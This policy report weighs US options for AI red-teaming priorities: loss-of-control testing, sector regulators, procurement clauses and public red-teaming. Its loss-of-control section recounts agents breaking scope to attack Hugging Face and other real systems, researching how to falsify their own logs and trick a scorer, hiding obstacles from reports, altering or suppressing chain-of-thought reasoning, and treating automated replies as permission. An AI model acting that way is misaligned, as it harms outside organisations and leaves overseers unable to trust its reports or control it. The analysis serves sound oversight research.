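Thirty days is enough to run existing tests. Twelve consecutive runs of Zero Energy would take about eight days at GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed and about three weeks at GPT-6 Astra's. Testers with enough computers can run them all at once.

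The testing window is too short to build new tests. If a model does something that no existing test measures, as the Astra models did when they carried out what AISI calls original security research, the testers can record it but don't have time to design a proper follow-up. This is partly why AISI regards its results as a minimum for what these models can do.

A one-month window also suits cyber much better than biology. The novice trial needed eight weeks in the laboratory alone, so even the 90 days in the earlier draft would barely have covered the practical work. An agency that applied the one-month window to every core risk area would end up relying on benchmarks for biology.

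The schedule leaves little room for accidents either. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents in one of its cyber evaluations took action against real people outside their task, an incident it reported in August. It did not resume most testing until around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A similar pause in the United States could take up the whole review period for any model that arrived during the pause.

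## The case for treating loss of control as a core area

No attacker was directing the agents that made AISI pause its tests, and nobody had told them to act against real people. Supporters of including loss of control argue that a list of core areas built around malicious users will miss this kind of harm. When the harm starts with the system, the user may have asked for something harmless, so safeguards that screen requests would find nothing suspicious.

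The more modest case for treating loss of control as a core area is about agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. It doesn't require believing that AI systems want power. Developers now run very large numbers of agents, and some break rules or deceive people to finish a task. An investigator of the largest incident so far, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. Executive Order 14110 named evasion of human control as a danger in 2023, but no agency has a current public instruction to test commercial models for it.

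### What testers look for

Most tests check whether an agent stays in scope, meaning within the systems and actions its operator has authorised. The tester gives the agent a job with limits and a temptation to cross them, such as an easier route outside the limits or a task that the agent can't finish inside them. The tester then reads the record of what the agent did. Violations are common in cyber tests. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

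Testers also look for agents that deceive their operators. An agent might leave failures out of its report, alter its own records, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. The basic check is to compare the agent's account of its work with independent logs. According to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that two of its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

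Test awareness makes both kinds of result harder to trust. A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than usual, or worse if it treats a simulated victim as not needing protection. Testers can run the same task with more and fewer signs of artificiality and compare the results, but hiding every sign is difficult. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, an agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

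Testers often look for test awareness in a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. That evidence is becoming less reliable. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports OpenAI's results on whether models could alter their written reasoning when told to. For reasoning of medium length, GPT-6 Astra did so in 60.9 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent. A model that can alter its reasoning on request may never do so unprompted. But OpenAI also found that Astra sometimes wrote much less when told that someone was monitoring its reasoning. In some of its successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning.

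### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026). METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

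On 8 July, OpenAI started a cyber test with tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them.

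The test set-up explains much of this. The tasks were broken, and the agents communicated through a shared system that was not designed to keep them apart. OpenAI's monitoring was also poor. According to a letter from members of Congress cited in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, OpenAI did not know about the attack for roughly a week.

An agent with an impossible task can report that it has failed. These agents instead joined an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was out of scope. They also extensively researched how to falsify their own records. METR found successful, small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face, but it wouldn't have changed how the agents responded to failure.

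The investigation can't show how common this response is. METR analysed only agents that had used the message board, and most of the agents OpenAI launched never did. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that it disclosed every important redaction.

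### Anthropic's change of mind

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cyber tests. In August it found a fourth incident, from January 2026. The same outside partner had built all the tests. In each one, the instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also did not state which systems were in scope.

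Anthropic first described the three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that description after more analysis. It now attributes the behaviour partly to "recklessness", a willingness to keep pursuing a task when doing so could cause harm, and partly to biased reasoning about whether the targets were real.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic's researchers re-ran the model from several points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of the original evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5, which were much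 more likely to recognise a real system. The configuration error made the incident possible, but it can't explain these results.

The instructions mattered more for Claude Opus 4.7. In its reasoning, it correctly identified the target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped on its own after recognising that its target was real, but that may have been luck, because it continued in most re-runs.

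Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. It was investigating its own products, which is a reason for caution, but its revised account is less flattering than the original, and it has agreed to give METR wide access for a separate investigation. The incidents are therefore good evidence that agents can be reckless, but weak evidence that they have aims of their own.

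### What the UK tests add

The incident that led to AISI's pause took place between 25 and 28 July 2026. AISI identified 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so the 19 actions were far from independent.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. Internet access does make such attacks unsurprising, but it doesn't explain why an agent would deceive someone. According to Scientific American, AISI called the Mythos 5 episode its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.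 The target, a software project maintainer, rejected the agent's code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

On 28 September, AISI published a more controlled test, in which every target was simulated. It measured how often models went outside their assignment to carry out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The GPT-5.5 result is less certain because AISI ran fewer tests on that model.

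This comparison is better evidence about the models than any of the real incidents. Astra and Sol faced the same kind of test, so a flaw in the set-up can't easily explain why Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's. The 29.2 per cent figure does depend on the set-up. The rate fell substantially when AISI rewrote the instructions to put everything outside a short list off limits, though Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

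Astra also often asked for permission, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor would presumably have said no. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results, since Astra may have attacked more freely after noticing signs that the targets were artificial.

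In OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, by contrast, Astra produced roughly half as many serious warnings of misbehaviour as Sol, Financial Express reports. Both results could be correct, because ordinary coding work is less likely than a hacking exercise to elicit misbehaviour. An agency that ran only one of these tests could rank the two models in the wrong order for the uses it cares about.

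### Two proposals in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a federal testing programme before any of these incidents. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would set up tests at the Department of Energy for the most advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part before deploying a system, and those who refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill lists loss of control among the risks to test for, along with "scheming", its term for an AI system deceiving its operators or undermining their oversight.

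The bill has not become law. Federal testing was still voluntary in October 2026, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). If neither the bill nor a successor passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

The second proposal is a letter from Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, dated 13 October 2026. They wrote to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and head of the White House's super intelligence task force, and to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office. Johnson reports that the senators want federal sites to test AI models for:

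- advanced cyber capabilities;
- biological or chemical threats;
- threats to critical infrastructure;
- techniques for escaping sandboxes;
- other autonomous rule-breaking behaviour.

Testing would take place at CAISSI, the Department of Energy and the national laboratories. The senators would also open it to universities, independent research organisations and qualified companies. They want the administration to give CAISSI the budget and technical staff to keep up with new models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

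Two of the five areas on this list concern loss of control, a larger share than on any federal list since 2023. The list omits nuclear weapons, which is odd because the proposed sites include the laboratories that design them. The letter has no legal force and can't compel a reluctant developer, whereas the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would.

To support their request, the senators write that companies and researchers are examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models escaped sandboxes, bypassed safeguards, evaded monitoring or took "other unexpected actions". The last category could include many trivial events, so the total is weak evidence of severity. The detailed investigations are better evidence for the proposal.

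Ten House members from both parties also drew on those investigations, citing METR's figures in a 15 September letter calling for new legislation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. President Trump had argued the day before that the government already had enough authority over AI companies. The disagreement continued into December. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that House Democrats plan investigations and new rules, while Republicans complain that federal agencies aren't enforcing existing laws.

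### Is there a threat model, and can anyone measure it?

Critics say that "loss of control" is too vague to test. The term can mean an agent that breaks rules to finish the job it was given, or an AI system that pursues its own goals and resists attempts to shut it down. The two need different tests. The 2026 incidents are examples of the first kind, but an agency could easily use them to justify a programme about the second, which is a much more speculative danger.

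An agency can avoid this by writing down the narrower threat model. In NIST's four-part format, the actor would be an agent on a legitimate assignment. In the chain of events, the agent would meet an obstacle, find a way around it outside its scope, and continue without its operator noticing. The model would contribute its technical skill and its tendency to continue, and the harm would fall on the owners of the systems it entered. This threat model is at least as specific as most for cybercrime, and real cases support it.

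Measurement is a harder problem. Before the incidents, Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a cyber exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no permitted solution. Developers can add such a test afterwards, as Anthropic has done, but the next failure may look different. AISI calls detecting new kinds of failure an open technical question. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September, stating that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

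This problem is worse when violations are rare. If testers run a scenario 100 times and see no violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes roughly 30,000 clean runs, which is impractical when each test lasts many hours. Even at that rate, a company that ran a million similar tasks a day could expect up to 100 violations daily.

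Supporters can reply that a test can be useful without proving a model safe, because it can show that one model is worse than another or that a model fails often enough to need more work. Such tests have already changed a decision. OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users accurately what it had done, as Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports. Loss of control therefore does well on whether anyone would act on a bad result, but only moderately on whether the test is valid.

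### Who in government would run the tests?

No federal agency has established expertise in loss of control comparable to the Department of Energy's in nuclear weapons. The people with the most experience investigating misbehaving AI agents work for the developers, AISI, or small groups such as METR and Redwood.

This is true, and it counts against an immediate large programme, but government could still add something. METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI invited it. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in September that OpenAI tightly controls who gets access to unreleased models and that nondisclosure agreements limit what outside researchers can discuss. Federal testers could be more independent, but not fully independent while their own access also depended on the companies' consent.

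Testing for loss of control also uses some of the same skills as cyber testing. AISI found out-of-scope behaviour in the same kind of exercises it uses to measure hacking ability. A federal cyber team could start by checking its existing transcripts for scope violations, which would cost far less than building a new programme.

### A job for security staff?

The hardest objection to answer is that these incidents were failures of containment. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. It also found that the classifiers on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. If isolation and classifiers solve the problem, the government should require developers to install these safeguards and then inspect them, much as it does with hazardous laboratories. Testing how each new model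 tends to behave would then be an unnecessary expense.

Every real break-in described here also happened during testing. A new federal programme would add exercises in which capable agents run without their usual safeguards, so it could cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

A federal review just before release can also start too late, as it would have for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, some of which were running on an unreleased model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* makes a related argument about an earlier model, whose most worrying behaviour appeared only when Anthropic's staff were using it internally. The institute still considers testing before deployment necessary, but it would rely mainly on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation for control.

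Supporters answer that containment isn't enough. An agent is useful because it can reach real systems, so customers will connect it to the internet even if testers don't. They will also give it vague instructions and impossible tasks, so the flaws in these test set-ups resemble the conditions of ordinary use. Monitoring can fail too. Painter told Congress that companies now rely largely on AI systems to watch other AI systems. New monitors that Anthropic tried out, which read a model's written reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch the behaviour reliably, so this evidence supports using several layers of protection, including the model's own conduct.

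The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because an agency can also red-team containment. Testers could place a capable agent in a copy of a developer's test environment, with dummy targets outside it, and measure whether the agent gets out and how long the staff take to notice. This would be compatible with what Cantwell and Rounds want, which is for federal standards to cover the environments where companies train and test their models. The tests could also happen months before a model's release.

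### Evidence that would decide the question

A useful experiment would vary the set-up and the model separately. Testers would give several models the same jobs, some solvable and some impossible, and state the scope clearly in half of the runs and vaguely in the rest. If violations almost disappeared when the scope was clear, better instructions and isolation would deserve most of the money. If some models kept breaking clear rules while others did not, the case for testing each new model would be much stronger. AISI's September results for Astra are closer to the second outcome, but AISI's rewritten instructions also removed much of the behaviour.

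Researchers also need to find out whether simulated results predict real ones. Developers could record confirmed violations per million tasks in ordinary use, rank models by that rate, and compare the ranking with the one from tests. If the rankings agreed across five or six models, an agency could trust the cheaper test. If they didn't, the agency would do better to spend on monitoring and measurement research, and keep loss of control on a list of risks to watch.

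The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular rounds of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results) and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Anthropic looked for a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and didn't find one, though the behaviour has generally become less common in its newer models. In a simulation of the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent each for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The case for a permanent federal test area will be weaker if the rate falls close to zero in later models and stays there in tests their developers haven't seen.

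## The case for letting sector regulators set priorities

Supporters of letting sector regulators set priorities start with the places where people use AI models, like hospitals, banks, pipelines and benefit offices, rather than with dangers that testers look for in the model itself, such as weapons, hacking and loss of control. They expect most of the harm to come from ordinary use, through errors, unfair decisions and petty fraud. A wrong drug dose or a wrongly refused loan is minor by national security standards, but a system that handles millions of cases can make many such mistakes.

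Supporters of this approach also argue that the agencies in each field know the most about how things go wrong there. A bank examiner knows how fraudsters open accounts, and a medical device reviewer knows which software faults have hurt patients. Those agencies can also order a firm to fix a problem, whereas CAISI depends on the firm's consent. On this view, each regulator should name the worst AI harms in its field, and the federal government should build its list of core risk areas from the regulators' lists.

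In the hypothetical budget earlier, consumer fraud got no testing time because red-teaming models could avert only 5 per cent of the loss. Supporters of the sector approach can accept that figure but argue that the testers attacked the wrong target. If test attacks on a bank's own account-opening system could avert 20 per cent of the loss, the best split of the 60 weeks would be about 30 for biology, 20 for cyber and 10 for fraud. Fraud would start to get time once testing could avert roughly 10 per cent. These numbers are still invented, but they show how much the ranking depends on what the testers attack.

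### Testing a product in use

A developer trains a general model and sells it to customers in many sectors. A product in use combines that model with instructions, a firm's own data, other software, and staff who act on the output. Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft discharge summaries. Testers can check whether the general model gives the correct safe dose of a common drug. But they have to test the hospital's product to find out whether a summary gives the right patient's dose, and whether a tired nurse notices when it doesn't.

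Red teamers can also attack a product in ways that make no sense for the model alone. They might hide an instruction in a scanned referral letter to see whether the system follows it, or admit two patients with the same name. They can also plant errors to see whether staff catch them. If the system drafts 10,000 summaries a week, 1 per cent contain a serious error and staff catch 80 per cent of those, 20 bad summaries a week get through. Halving the model's error rate would cut that to ten. Raising the share that staff catch to 90 per cent would do the same and might be cheaper, but the hospital can only compare the two options if someone has tested the system together with the staff who check it.

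Product testing also has a weakness. If a thousand hospitals use the same model, a flaw in it will turn up a thousand times, and none of the hospitals can fix it.

### Who regulates and who only helps

Sector regulators and sector risk management agencies are easy to confuse because one department can contain both. The Department of Health and Human Services is the risk management agency for health care, and it includes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. In electricity the roles are separate. The Department of Energy helps utilities manage risk, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves and enforces reliability standards for the grid.

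*Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Government Accountability Office review, describes risk management agencies as the day-to-day federal contact for their sectors. A 2021 statute gives them duties that include assessing risks and providing expertise, both of which they can do without any power to regulate. The federal government ran its main trial of the sector approach through these agencies.

### Seventeen assessments in 90 days

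Executive Order 14110 gave these agencies until 29 January 2024 to assess how AI could endanger critical infrastructure and required them to repeat the assessment every year. Nine agencies submitted 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for election infrastructure.

CISA, which coordinated the work, supplied a template with three kinds of risk: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI. Supporters of a sector approach care most about the failures, because the national security lists don't cover an AI system that malfunctions at a water plant without being attacked.

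GAO then checked each assessment against six steps that it had drawn from federal guidance.

| Step | Result across the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 did so fully, 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | All 17 did so fully |
| Identify potential risks | 16 did so partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | None did so fully |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 did so fully, 1 not at all |
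| Match those measures to particular risks | 7 did so partly, 10 not at all |

Only one assessment estimated how likely a harm was, and none measured the level of risk, which requires both the likelihood and the size of the damage. The agencies had therefore produced long lists of uses, dangers and remedies that gave an official no basis for ranking the dangers or picking three areas for red teaming.

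This result counts against the claim that sector agencies know the failures in their fields. The agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short, that uses of AI were changing quickly and that they had little data. Their best defence is that most of them followed the template, which did not ask for likelihood. Leaving it out is therefore weak evidence that they couldn't have assessed it.

The trial also provides only limited evidence about regulators. GAO did not identify which agency wrote each assessment, because the contents could be sensitive. Outsiders therefore can't check whether agencies that inspect companies did better than agencies that only advise them.

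The Department of Homeland Security drew on the work for safety guidelines it issued to infrastructure owners in April 2024, but those guidelines are not a ranked list of risks for testers.

### What followed in 2025 and 2026

In August 2024, CISA issued a better template that let agencies express risks as percentages or rankings. GAO judged that the template still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. Homeland Security agreed and promised further guidance by 31 March 2025. The agencies were due to finish a second round of assessments by the end of January.

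President Trump rescinded Order 14110, including its instruction to write them, on 20 January 2025, about ten days before the deadline. GAO's later update on its recommendation does not mention a second round. It lists the recommendation as open, and as of February 2026 Homeland Security expected to finish on 31 March 2027, two years after its original date.

The department says the cause is a pause on National Security Memorandum 22, President Biden's April 2024 directive on protecting infrastructure, while the administration reviews its policy. Bureaucracy Times' *The Directive That Vanished While Everyone Kept Filing the Paperwork* (2026), a post on a little-known blog, reports that by August the memorandum was no longer on the White House's public website, citing a footnote in a GAO report. The risk management agencies keep their statutory duties whatever happens to the memorandum, but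 they have lost the annual instruction to assess AI.

The administration's newer strategies could revive the idea. The White House's *2026 National Resilience Strategy*, published in June, calls for officials to quantify risk from "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". Someone who would put hospital errors ahead of engineered pandemics could cite that line. But it also calls for risk to be quantified, and the sector assessments contained almost no numbers.

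CISA published its own strategy on 26 October. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026), the agency will support a National Risk Register and create ways for sector risk management agencies to act locally. A register that quantified AI risks in each sector would meet much of GAO's request. However, The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026) relays a trade publication's finding that the strategy contains little about AI.

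CISA may also lack the staff. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an agency rebuilding after staffing cuts, which The Vanguard USA puts at roughly a third of the workforce. *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA dropped those assessments in September because of its workload, so it will struggle to coordinate 17 new ones.

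### What three regulators can demand

Sector regulators would mostly have to fit AI red teaming into older rules on product safety and computer security, and how well it fits depends on the sector.

The FDA's main power under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is to keep unsafe medical devices off the market. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat patients, though in 2016 Congress exempted some tools that support doctors' decisions. A 2022 amendment requires makers of internet-connected devices to show the FDA how they will find and fix security flaws. FDA guidance recommends penetration testing, in which hired attackers try to break in. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommended that makers of AI devices report how well the software performs for different groups of patients, which is the closest the agency comes to asking for a bias test.

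FDA guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that skips a recommended test has to persuade reviewers some other way, so manufacturers have more reason to follow an FDA recommendation than most others. The agency's authority extends only to the device maker, however. If a company builds a diagnostic tool on a general model, the FDA can ask that company for evidence about the model, but the company has to get it from the model's developer, who may decline.

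Banks face closer supervision, because the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency send examiners into banks and can issue orders that courts will enforce. Their security standards, under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, require a bank to test its key controls regularly and have independent people run or review the tests. An examiner could reasonably expect those tests to include attacks on an AI system that approves payments. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Comptroller also issued guidance asking banks to have independent staff challenge the models they rely on, though it was written for statistical models and, unlike the security standards, is not mandatory.

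The Bank Service Company Act gives bank regulators a power that the FDA lacks, the power to examine outside firms that perform certain services for banks. The Act plainly covers a company that processes a bank's payments. It is less clear whether it covers a developer that sells the bank general access to a chatbot, and the developer would probably argue that it doesn't.

The Treasury is the risk management agency for finance. In that role it can gather information and convene banks, but it mostly relies on voluntary cooperation. (Its part in the cyber review under Order 14409 is separate.) However, one of its bureaus, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), writes binding rules against money laundering.

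The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) comes closest to requiring red teams by name. It regulates the security of pipelines, railways and buses as well as airports. After a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline in 2021, TSA began issuing security directives, which it can do without public comment. The July 2022 version required operators of critical pipelines to plan assessments of their cyber defences, using methods such as penetration testing and red teams. A permanent rule for pipeline, rail and bus operators was still a proposal when the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* was published.

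TSA's red teams attack networks, so they would notice an AI control system that an intruder could take over. They would have no particular reason to notice one that misreads demand and sends too much gas down a line. That is a pipeline safety problem, which falls to a different regulator, in the Transportation Department.

| Regulator | Can require | Can recommend | Can only request |
|---|---|---|---|
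| FDA | Evidence of safety, and a plan for security flaws, from makers of devices | Penetration tests; performance results for different groups of patients | Test records from the developer of a general model |
| Bank regulators | Regular independent tests of key controls, from banks | Independent challenge of the models a bank relies on | Tests by developers whose services fall outside the Bank Service Company Act |
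| TSA | Assessment plans with adversarial methods, from pipeline operators under its directives | Security measures for operators outside the directives | Anything from an AI developer |

All three regulators can require someone to test an AI product, so they do hold legal powers that CAISI lacks. But none has a clear right to test the general model underlying the product. They are also better equipped to demand security tests than tests for error or unfairness, although the everyday harms that motivate the sector approach are mostly errors and unfairness.

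### The government as a customer

Federal agencies buy a lot of AI for their own use, and as customers they can ask for things in a contract that a regulator has no power to order. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets the terms for these purchases.

On 3 April 2025, OMB issued one memorandum on using AI and another on buying it, both replacing Biden-era versions. The memorandum on use requires agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, which roughly means systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. If an agency cannot reduce the risk enough, it must stop using the system. The memorandum on buying is more about cost, competition and avoiding dependence on one vendor, judging by the summary in AGORA's database entry *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence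 in Government)*.

How much scrutiny an AI tool gets depends heavily on whether it counts as high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that tools that support the evaluation of job applicants probably don't, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), presumably because a person still makes the decision. But a tool that summarises 400 applications for a busy manager can still disadvantage applicants, and it would now get less scrutiny.

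OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, covers what agencies must ask vendors of large language models. Four items are compulsory:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test scores;
- instructions and other resources for users;
- a way for users to report bad outputs.

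Red teaming is on a longer optional list, along with the results of the vendor's bias tests. An agency may ask for these items if it decides it needs more assurance. Even then, the memorandum is about two principles from an executive order, truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Wrong advice about insulin would breach the first, but neither principle covers a model that leaks patients' records or obeys an instruction hidden in a document.

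The memorandum also explicitly excludes agencies' regulation of other people's AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs could use it when buying a chatbot for its hospitals, but the FDA could not use it to get records from a device maker. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and leaves existing contracts under weak scrutiny. The first objection is more serious for red teaming because a vendor chooses which tests to run and describe.

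A newer contract clause partly addresses her point. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, made it effective on 19 October 2026. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that the government may run automated assessments of a purchased model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". The government can also suspend use of the model at any time. Vendors have seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards.

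This is a stronger right to test than any of the three regulators has over a general model, but an agency with no testers will not use it. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes a more procedural approach at the Defense Department, where standard contract language gives vendors 15 business days to answer a notice about an output that seems to break the two principles. A red team would look for such outputs instead of waiting for someone to notice one.

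Federal purchasing could still help outside government. Vendors tend to sell the same model to everyone, so a fix that a federal buyer requires may also reach private hospitals.

### Red teaming open to the public

Supporters of the sector approach often add that security specialists are the wrong people to find some harms. A tester who is good at breaking into networks may not notice that a chatbot gives worse advice to people who write in Tagalog.

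Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises AI evaluations, tried recruiting much more widely for three exercises in late 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercises.

The first was part of a NIST pilot programme on the risks and impacts of AI. Any US resident aged 18 or over could join, and 457 people enrolled. They worked online in September and October, trying to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser get facts wrong, and a film and television assistant reveal spoilers. This kind of testing doesn't require a security clearance. The low stakes were probably deliberate, since the pilot was also a trial of the method.

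The testers for a second exercise, at a security conference in October, came from the 30 highest scorers. Two teams attacked office software from four companies, looking for six categories of risk. They also judged whether NIST's AI 600-1, which lists twelve generative AI risks, was a useful guide to testing. The third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested for cultural bias in nine countries and languages.

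Kennedy and colleagues argue that companies' internal teams miss harms because they know too much about the product, use the developer's own categories and are too alike. That is plausible, and they report that the Singapore exercise supplied data for new benchmarks. But their short paper doesn't give the number or severity of the problems testers found, and it doesn't compare public testers with experts on the same system. Bias was the main target only in Singapore. Several of the paper's contributors work for Humane Intelligence or its partners and are describing their own projects.

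The exercises therefore show that a government can recruit hundreds of ordinary people to red-team AI. We don't yet know whether those people find serious harms that experts miss, but it would not be hard to find out. An agency could give a public team and a security team the same product and the same number of hours, mix their findings, and have judges rate the severity of each one without knowing who found it. If the public team found many serious harms that the security team missed, every sector regulator would have a reason to copy the method.

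### Following one finding to the banks

The sector approach needs a way to tell a regulator when someone discovers that a model threatens its firms. Suppose a developer's testers find that a new model can produce forged documents and a live video face to match. They try these against a copy of a commercial identity-checking product, and 30 of 100 attempts open an account, a success rate that a money-laundering group would pay well for.

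The developer can strengthen the model's safeguards and tell CAISI about the finding, but it may only strengthen the safeguards. No federal rule requires it to report the finding, and fraud is not among the areas in the White House Accord, so the company's staff might treat the finding as an ordinary product fault.

Even if the finding reaches CAISI, it may not fit the center's stated focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Defeating an identity check is arguably a cybersecurity matter, but a busy team could just as easily decide that it isn't their responsibility. The classified benchmark under Order 14409 might also miss it, since forging a face involves no software flaw.

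CAISI would then have to tell the Treasury and the bank regulators, and the finding is most likely to stall at this step. The Treasury was not a founding member of the TRAINS Taskforce and may not have joined since. Memorandum 25 gave agencies a deadline for sending results to CAISI but set no comparable deadline for CAISI to warn a sector regulator. CAISI's staff also have to protect the developer's trade secrets, which federal employees can go to prison for disclosing without authority. A cautious lawyer could spend weeks deciding what the Treasury is allowed to see.

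There may be a procedure for this that outsiders don't know about. Tucker (2026) reports in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the new federal process remain confidential. If the procedure is confidential too, it does little to help a bank find out who will warn it.

The Treasury already has a working way to warn banks. In November 2024 its financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, sent them an alert about criminals using deepfakes to get past identity checks, with a list of warning signs. FinCEN based the alert on suspicious activity that banks had already reported, so the warning came after the attacks had begun. A finding from CAISI could let FinCEN warn banks before the first attack. Banks would also have a legal reason to act on the warning. Federal rules require them to verify a new customer well enough to form a reasonable belief about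 who that person is, and a bank would have difficulty claiming such a belief if it knew its check failed three times in ten.

Each bank would still need samples of the forgeries to find out whether its own system fails. Neither the developer nor CAISI will want to hand those out. They could follow the NNSA's example with nuclear topics and share something less dangerous than the secret itself, in this case a set of forged identities for invented people, without the method for making more. They would also need a confidential way to discuss the forgeries, but the legal framework for such talks between government and infrastructure companies ended in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*.

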